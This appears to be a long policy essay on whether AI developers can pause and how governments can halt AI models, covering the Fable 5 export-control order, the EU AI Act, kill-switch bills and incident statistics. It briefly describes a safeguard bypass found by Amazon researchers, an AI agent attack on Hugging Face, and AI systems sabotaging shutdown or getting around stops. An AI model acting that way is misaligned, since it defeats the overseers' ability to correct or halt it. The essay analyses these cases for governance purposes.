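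Actions that companies take to their own disadvantage are better evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic delayed a training run without any agreement from its rivals. In both versions of the game, a company that expects its rival to ship should ship too, so neither pause makes much sense unless the companies expected others to wait or gained something from waiting alone.

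Amodei explains how the second possibility could arise. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If reputation and recruitment raised the value of waiting alone from 0 to 1.5, and shipping alone were worth 2, a company would do better to wait whatever its rival did.

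Amodei calls this the Race to the Top. He concedes that it works better for a company that is ahead, though he accepts that a company in second place can also set an example. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the approach does more harm than good, because Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to adopt its safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race towards superintelligence.

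The game assumes that both companies would rather wait together than launch together. Amodei thinks a pause would be undesirable as well as infeasible, which casts doubt on that assumption for a long pause. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about a race, so the other two could count against a pause even if every country and company joined it.

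Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. If Amodei says yes, competition is what prevents a long pause, and inspectors and treaties could help. If he says no, removing the competition would not change his mind.

Amodei has changed his mind about shorter slowdowns. In his September essay, he wrote that proposals to slow AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers have alignment work they could do in that time.

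### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

Amodei calls Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks substantial because developers' leads are so short. If Anthropic led its closest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead. The same delay would use up about 15 per cent of a nine-month lead over a Chinese developer.

That arithmetic assumes that Anthropic stands still while everyone else carries on at the same speed. But Anthropic's smaller experiments will make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. Its rivals may also slow down when it does, if they depend on its progress.

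ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this case about China. The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese companies also learn from published research, buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and may benefit from stolen secrets.

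ChinaTalk argues that the effect of an American slowdown depends on how companies slow down. If they hold back finished models for another six months, Chinese developers also go six months without new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. If they limit the computing power or automation used in research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. It also says that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

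This is a serious objection to the claim that whoever stops is replaced, but the estimates rest on little evidence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but an American slowdown would also hurt them less because they would already be getting less help from American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, recommend asking how large the gap would be during a slowdown, since the present gap reflects everything that Chinese developers gain from American work.

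American chip restrictions announced in late 2026 are likely to slow Chinese AI developers over the next year, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That would make it easier for the United States to wait.

None of this protects Anthropic from OpenAI. A company that slowed alone might lose customers to another American company. A rule that slowed every American developer could leave their positions relative to each other roughly unchanged and still preserve the national lead.

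### What investors have paid for

A company also needs enough money to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. They conclude that the companies will not be able to slow down because capital "bets on speed".

If Anthropic had to pay the full $517 billion in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week. During a delay, the company could still get some value from that spending by using the computers to serve customers or do safety research. But if customers left for competitors' better models, Anthropic would owe the same amount and have less income. The commitments therefore make a long halt much more dangerous to the company than a short one.

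Hindustan Times describes a similar difference among Chinese developers. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have other sources of income, while smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot must keep releasing models to raise money. A smaller laboratory may therefore have the power to stop deploying its models but be unable to survive a long pause.

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, which could help the company survive a delay. The listing also gave it a public share price and many new owners who expect a return. Investors valued Anthropic at as much as $2 trillion on the first day, but the valuation later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can weigh its stated purpose against profit, but it may still need investors' money later.

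On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. Investors may have liked the delay, but other events around the same time could also explain the rise. At the least, the announcement did not cause the immediate collapse that a simple account of investor pressure might predict.

Technology shares were recovering from a severe fall. Alphabet rose more than 7 per cent that day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose almost 9 per cent (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*). Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 offering price the week before, and had already risen 10.98 per cent on the Friday (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

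There was also an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which some experts dismissed as overblown (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Kiplinger's *Stocks Close Out Volatile November With a Win* reports that speculation about AI and encryption helped push up the shares of the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare by 10.1 and 11.8 per cent. Investors who believed the rumour might have bought Anthropic's shares because its models seemed stronger than expected.

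Economists try to separate such influences with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from what happened on the day:

Unexplained return = actual return − expected return

The Nasdaq index rose about 1.5 per cent that Monday. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in step with it, 14.4 percentage points of their rise would be left to explain, or 11.4 if they normally moved three times as much. Nobody could estimate the normal relationship well, because Monday was only the company's seventh day of trading. A share that rises 11 per cent on a Friday may also rise 14 per cent on a Monday without any special reason.

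An event study also needs investors to learn the news on the day, and they already knew some of it. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so the share price may have reflected it from the start. In his essay, Amodei added how long the delay would last and what the company would do with the time, but he also called for new laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and investors might have welcomed those laws while disliking the delay.

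Even if the delay caused the entire rise, it could have done so for several reasons. Investors may have expected fewer accidents and lawsuits, or lower spending for a few weeks, or they may have inferred that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. An investor with any of these views could welcome a six-week delay and still sell if they expected the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

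## What governments can order before and after release

A company can delay only its own model, but a government can also make rivals wait, at least those within its borders. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw a leading AI model three days after launch, the first time it had done so. It used export controls, which exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The episode is good evidence that a state can stop a model quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do so lawfully or for reasons that anyone else can check.

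### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems against hackers. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI programs called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

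That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem with White House officials on a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

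Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

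Formally, Lutnick had only redirected the models by changing who could use them. In practice this stopped deployment altogether, because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from its foreign ones. Officials had demanded a full withdrawal earlier that day, so they probably got what they wanted. But a company that had already verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving the American ones.

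Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left Fable 5 restricted. In his letter that day, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

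Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

### What officials knew and what the law allowed

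Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood from talking to officials that they were worried about a technique that essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Several weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Amazon had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

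Anthropic ran those tests itself and chose the expert, but it named the models, so anyone else with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The government has not published its own assessment.

It was still reasonable to worry, because Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose hacking ability Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. A technique that bypasses Fable's safeguards to reach something harmless may help people find one that reaches something dangerous. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as an isolated case instead of fixing it or pausing access.

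Officials may also have had older reasons. They had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the affair damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan, who relay much of this from the *Washington Post*, also describe officials insisting on safeguards that nobody could get past, which many security experts think no developer can build. The government eventually accepted a much narrower fix and promises of cooperation, so either it dropped that demand or it had cared more about cooperation from the start.

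Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to review a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence, which is what Lutnick issued here. Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and said the department had evaluated the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that researchers at the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they reached that conclusion before 12 June, it is hard to see what assessment supported the order, but Anthropic doesn't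 say when they ran the tests.

The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require licences for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to every foreigner in the world, which had no precedent. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not one. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher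 at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

No court decided whether he was right. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic had complied with the order on the first evening because Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

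The government could therefore stop Fable 5, whether or not it had the formal authority it claimed, because the model ran on computers that an American company could switch off. A letter from Lutnick would not have stopped people from using copies of an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

### A release that the government asked OpenAI to slow down

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The government had requested this, and OpenAI gave it the partners' names. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider release, according to Mayer Brown, which does not name the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model. OpenAI released it to the general public on 9 July, so the government had redirected its deployment for about two weeks.

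OpenAI could legally have refused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements, which began in August 2024, under which developers let the Commerce Department test their models. OpenAI seems to have wanted to go faster, since it called the government's reviews unsustainable and, as Perez puts it, complied under protest. It might still have started with a small group of customers anyway, as developers sometimes do. Anthropic had just lost two models in one evening to a government order, and one person told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. If OpenAI complied because it feared a similar order, the government exercised power over GPT-5.6 without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

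On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models instead of a formal licensing system. Developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get early access. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order can't be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order therefore gives officials no power to hold back a model until they approve it, but it leaves in place their powers under other laws, such as the export-control statute that Lutnick used ten days later.

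At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may still decline to show the government its model, but after June it would have to consider that the bureau might limit the model's distribution. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through public rules for everyone.

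### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Earlier in 2026 the same administration had wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its models. The Pentagon asked for a contract allowing their use for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and the control of autonomous weapons. When they couldn't agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which the government had never done to an American business. The label barred the armed forces and defence contractors working for the Pentagon from using the models. By June, according to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had challenged the label in court.

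The government easily stopped its own use of Claude, as any customer can, but it failed to get Anthropic to drop its conditions. Bachrach and Baratz would call this force, because the government carried out its threat and Anthropic still did not comply. The lawsuit concerns the penalty, and even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from it.

The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Officials who were already angry with Anthropic may have judged Fable's risks correctly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those officials would have treated another company's model the same way. The Commerce Department could have reduced that doubt by publishing a test in advance and applying it to every developer.

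### A grounded aircraft and a ban on drilling

American officials have more established ways of stopping other dangerous technology, but these also have problems. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents. It kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had approved new pilot training.

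The aviation regulator had ample formal powers. It had to approve the aircraft before passengers could fly in it, and it did so after letting Boeing's own staff do much of the checking. After the first crash, the regulator's analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An AI regulator with the same powers could run into the same trouble, since the developer would again know the product best.

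A court can block a government's ban if the government hasn't justified it adequately, as happened with the American ban on deepwater drilling in 2010. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven people that April, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued with others, and a federal judge blocked the ban less than four weeks after it began. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure meant all the others were dangerous. The department had also given the impression that outside engineers supported the ban, when they had only reviewed other recommendations.

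The department responded in July with a new ban and a longer explanation, then lifted the ban in October. Although Hornbeck had won its case, drilling mostly stayed halted. In practice, the court made the department give better reasons but left it able to stop the rigs.

Hornbeck challenged the drilling ban under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts reject arbitrary government decisions. A customer of Anthropic could not have done the same, because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control statute from that kind of review. This is probably why Legion's complaint included the argument that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute, which is harder to prove than a poor explanation. The Fable order raised much the same doubt as the drilling ban about whether it was too broad, since two entire models were withdrawn over one narrow bypass, but Lutnick faced much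 less pressure to answer it.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has put more of its powers to stop AI into a single law, the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as programs that select job applicants or control the safety of a machine. General-purpose models like Claude and GPT have separate rules.

| Articles of the AI Act | Who acts | What they must or can do | Before or after release | Applies from |
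|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer of a high-risk system | Must design it so that the people overseeing it can halt it safely | Built in before, used after | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous | After | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79 to 83 | National authorities, with the European Commission settling disputes | Can order a system's correction, withdrawal or recall, or ban it from the national market | Mainly after | August 2026 |
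| 93 | European Commission | Can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Mainly after | August 2026 |
| 101 | European Commission | Can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | After | August 2026 |

Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can give its operator up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the operator does too little, the authority can ban the system in its own country. If another country or the Commission objects to the ban, the Commission decides under Article 81. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that is dangerous even though it follows all the rules. Article 80 covers developers who wrongly claim that their system isn't high-risk, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as a missing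 safety mark.

European product law also requires the authority to state the exact grounds for an order and, except in an emergency, normally to hear the company first. Lutnick gave Anthropic neither exact grounds nor a prior hearing. But a European authority that followed the ordinary procedure could hardly have removed Fable in an evening. If the bypass had been as dangerous as American officials feared, it could have done a lot of damage during two weeks of hearings.

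The Commission's power to withdraw general-purpose models is indirect. Article 93 allows it to "request" a withdrawal, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses. The main check before release applies to high-risk systems, whose developers must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements. In most of the listed areas of use, developers make that assessment themselves. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so it gives the Commission little say over whether a training run starts.

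AI agents will make the procedure harder to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents may not count as high-risk. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which could delay any intervention while they work out who is responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that European governments currently have enough technical staff and money to do the job. The EU has also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which is why the first two rows of the table have late dates.

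Neither the national authorities nor the Commission appears to have used these articles to take a system off the market. They had held the powers for only four months by the end of November 2026, so it is too early to conclude that they won't. European officials have, however, stopped an AI service under an older law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

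### What laws on stopping AI leave out

Perez, a law professor, examined forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Europe's rules are more detailed than most, but none of the forty fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may start again. American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and give nobody the power to halt a system. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

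Perez argues that a stop button is not enough to stop an AI system, and that rules must also settle what can technically be interrupted (technical affordances), who has authority to interrupt it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies doing so (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in that decision (epistemic standing).

The Fable order was weak on all four. Anthropic could cut off access to its models, but not for foreigners alone. Lutnick's authority was open to dispute, and nobody had said in advance what kind of bypass would justify a withdrawal. Amazon's concerns reached the Treasury Secretary by telephone, while Anthropic spent hours explaining its own findings to officials without changing the outcome. The one thing Perez admires is that the government restored access in steps as evidence about the new safeguards came in. Current laws contain almost nothing on how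 to restore access after a stop.

He compares four kinds of system to show how stopping gets harder. Anyone can see that a person is caught in an escalator, and anyone may press the button. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut its parts down in the right order, and stopping one train affects others on the line. AI agents may be running in several places under the control of different companies, and a capable agent might try to get around the stop. But people can fail to stop even an escalator. In February 2026 a man was caught at the bottom of one in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside him, and he died ten days later.

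The Asian laws differ in when they let governments intervene. One South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services". The country's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to stop or correct a breach. Vietnam's AI law requires developers to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and lets officials demand this. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and regulators can order them to suspend the service later. The Chinese rules come closest to requiring a licence for release, but officials use them largely to control chatbots' political output, so they may be a poor guide to how well a government could judge whether a model is dangerous.

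Perez wants companies to be able to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it. He would also let governments order interruptions at the infrastructure level, such as in the data centres that agents run on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence. Because he expects some stops to fail, he wants organisations to have fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

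### Bills that would create a power to halt

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems, and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year.

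Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how an order would work. The secretary would first have to find that a serious incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by restricting access or disabling one ability. The company would carry out the order and keep the model's weights and records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

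This power applies after deployment, so the bill would not let anyone block a launch because a model looked dangerous in tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It probably wouldn't have covered Fable either, since the incidents that Anadolu lists don't include a human user getting past a model's safeguards.

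The reporting deadline may be too slow for some emergencies. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Penalties for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, which would be a heavier burden for a small developer than for a leading one. A system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than that each day. A company that kept its system running would still have to consider lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

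Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects officials to misuse the power, and developers to settle for the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed on safety, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His doubt about speed is fair, given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents' attack. But the Fable order undermines his warning about misuse as an argument against legislation, since officials stopped a model without any such law. Under the bill, they would have to determine that an incident meeting its definition had occurred and respond in proportion, and a court could review their actions. Those limits might restrain officials less than they appear to, because the bill as described would not stop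 a Commerce Secretary from using export controls again.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027. It was still in committee in late November, and if Congress doesn't pass it in time, he will have to introduce it again. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with audits, transparency and incident reporting. Its original version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of that kind on developers.

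Amodei's proposed law against models whose safety lags behind their abilities would go further than either bill, because it could prevent a release or even a training run. In June, while obeying Lutnick's order, his company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the end of November, Amodei's law was still a proposal in an essay. Anyone drafting a bill from it would have to specify how officials should measure whether safety had kept up, and a judge like the one in the Hornbeck case would want officials to explain why that standard applied to the particular model they had blocked.

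The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal AI law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the rules' scope and timing as uncertain because a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

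## What can still be withdrawn after release, and how often it is

An order to halt an AI system helps only if it takes effect before the damage is permanent. Somebody has to notice the problem, somebody with authority has to decide to act, and somebody has to carry out the decision. If the clock starts when the harmful activity begins, a stop comes in time when

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time until the effect cannot be undone

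A better off switch shortens only the time to carry out the decision, which is often the shortest of the three.

### One fault in three kinds of system

Suppose an AI model turns out to help criminals break into a common accounting program, and they need 14 days to turn that help into an attack. If the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may well cut off access in time. If its staff notice after five days, its executives decide in two more, and its technicians close access in about five hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after receiving the government's letter, the developer has almost a week to spare. But if its staff took two months to understand the first signs, as OpenAI's engineers did with unauthorised network traffic that they first saw in May 2026, the stop would come nearly seven weeks late, even if closing access took only five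 seconds.

Now suppose the developer had published the model's weights. It could delete the file from its website within an hour, but it could not recall the weights once the first download finished. That might happen ten minutes after publication, too soon for anyone to have investigated a danger and decided what to do about it.

Taking the file down after release may still do some good. If people download 10,000 copies a day and the developer removes the file after a week, 70,000 copies remain, but that is fewer than if the file had stayed up for a year. The difference matters for harms that depend on many casual users, such as a flood of fake images, but much less for harms that one determined attacker can cause with one copy. The largest models also need more computing hardware than most people own, so many users rent it, and the rental companies can refuse to run a particular model.

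Perez describes how courts have used intermediaries to make information harder to find. In 2014 the European Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links to an old newspaper notice from search results for a man's name, even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the notice online. A website that hosts AI models could similarly make a dangerous model harder to find without destroying it.

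Regulators have also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. As Perez points out, an outsider can't easily confirm such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The threat of a perjury charge may make a known company comply, but it won't work on thousands of anonymous downloaders.

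A different problem with systems built into public services is that they may be withdrawn too late to help some of the people they harm. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses some claims. Each claimant sees only their own letter, so it takes six months for anyone to notice a pattern. The agency disputes the complaints for another year, then needs three months to restore the old process, for a total of 21 months. A tenant who lost her housing benefit in the first month may have been evicted in the third. Withdrawing the software after 21 months is too late to prevent an eviction like hers, but it still protects people who apply in the twenty-second month. Because the deadline differs from one effect to another, a late withdrawal can still be worthwhile.

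More frequent checks would detect faults sooner. If an inspector visits every six months, a fault that starts at a random moment will run for three months, on average, before anyone looks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools for intervening in what AI agents do.

The law could also postpone the deadline. Perez would have it require a pause before an agent's most consequential actions become final. For instance, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a company could keep deleted files recoverable. He would limit the pause to actions that could do enough harm to justify it, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

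### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to withdraw before anyone relies on it, but at that point people have had little chance to learn what it does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know what needs changing, industries, habits and other technologies have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

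Some faults are visible early, so the dilemma is not always an excuse for giving up on control. Even when they are not, Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available so that they could change course once they knew more.

A pilot project follows that advice, because it lets people learn about a system while they can still drop it without losing much. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a program that predicts burglaries, for four years. It involved a data protection officer from the start and commissioned an outside review, then decided not to continue. More recently, Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was still biased and did no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city dropped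 it, as *MIT Technology Review* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described in 2025. Amsterdam lost the money it had spent on development, but it still had caseworkers to do the job.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

An agency that has let its caseworkers go is in a much worse position. Suppose 400 caseworkers handled 8,000 claims a week, 20 each, and the agency kept only 100 of them after installing the software. If it switches the software off, those 100 can handle 2,000 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 6,000 a week. If hiring and training replacements takes 12 weeks, 72,000 people will end up waiting, many of them without money for rent. An official may therefore have a good reason to keep a faulty system running, although the agency created that reason by dismissing its staff.

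If the agency had kept 250 caseworkers, the backlog after 12 weeks would be 36,000. Keeping 150 more people than the software requires looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Perez thinks the law should require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep enough capacity to provide a defined minimum of service without AI. For example, the benefits agency might have to be able to process urgent claims by hand.

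Contracts can also tie an agency to a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of systems that governments paused or cancelled, describes how Indiana outsourced and automated its welfare applications under a contract with IBM. Thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover or other benefits, but IBM still expected the state to keep to the contract. Indiana cancelled it in 2009, and the two sides then fought in court for about a decade.

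Dependence also grows without anyone choosing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider how people might permanently lose their influence over the future through gradual delegation, with no single disaster to alert them. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely this is. They add that delegation alone doesn't mean people have permanently lost influence, because they may still have other options and institutions that can reverse it. An agency could test whether it still has such options by following Winner's suggestion and disconnecting its software for a week.

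### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often harmful AI systems get stopped. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. In 187 of those, AI had little to do with the harm, which left 1,213.

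The system was not stopped in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. In the remaining 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases. Only 32 stops, or 13 per cent, were technical cut-offs that worked in real time, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

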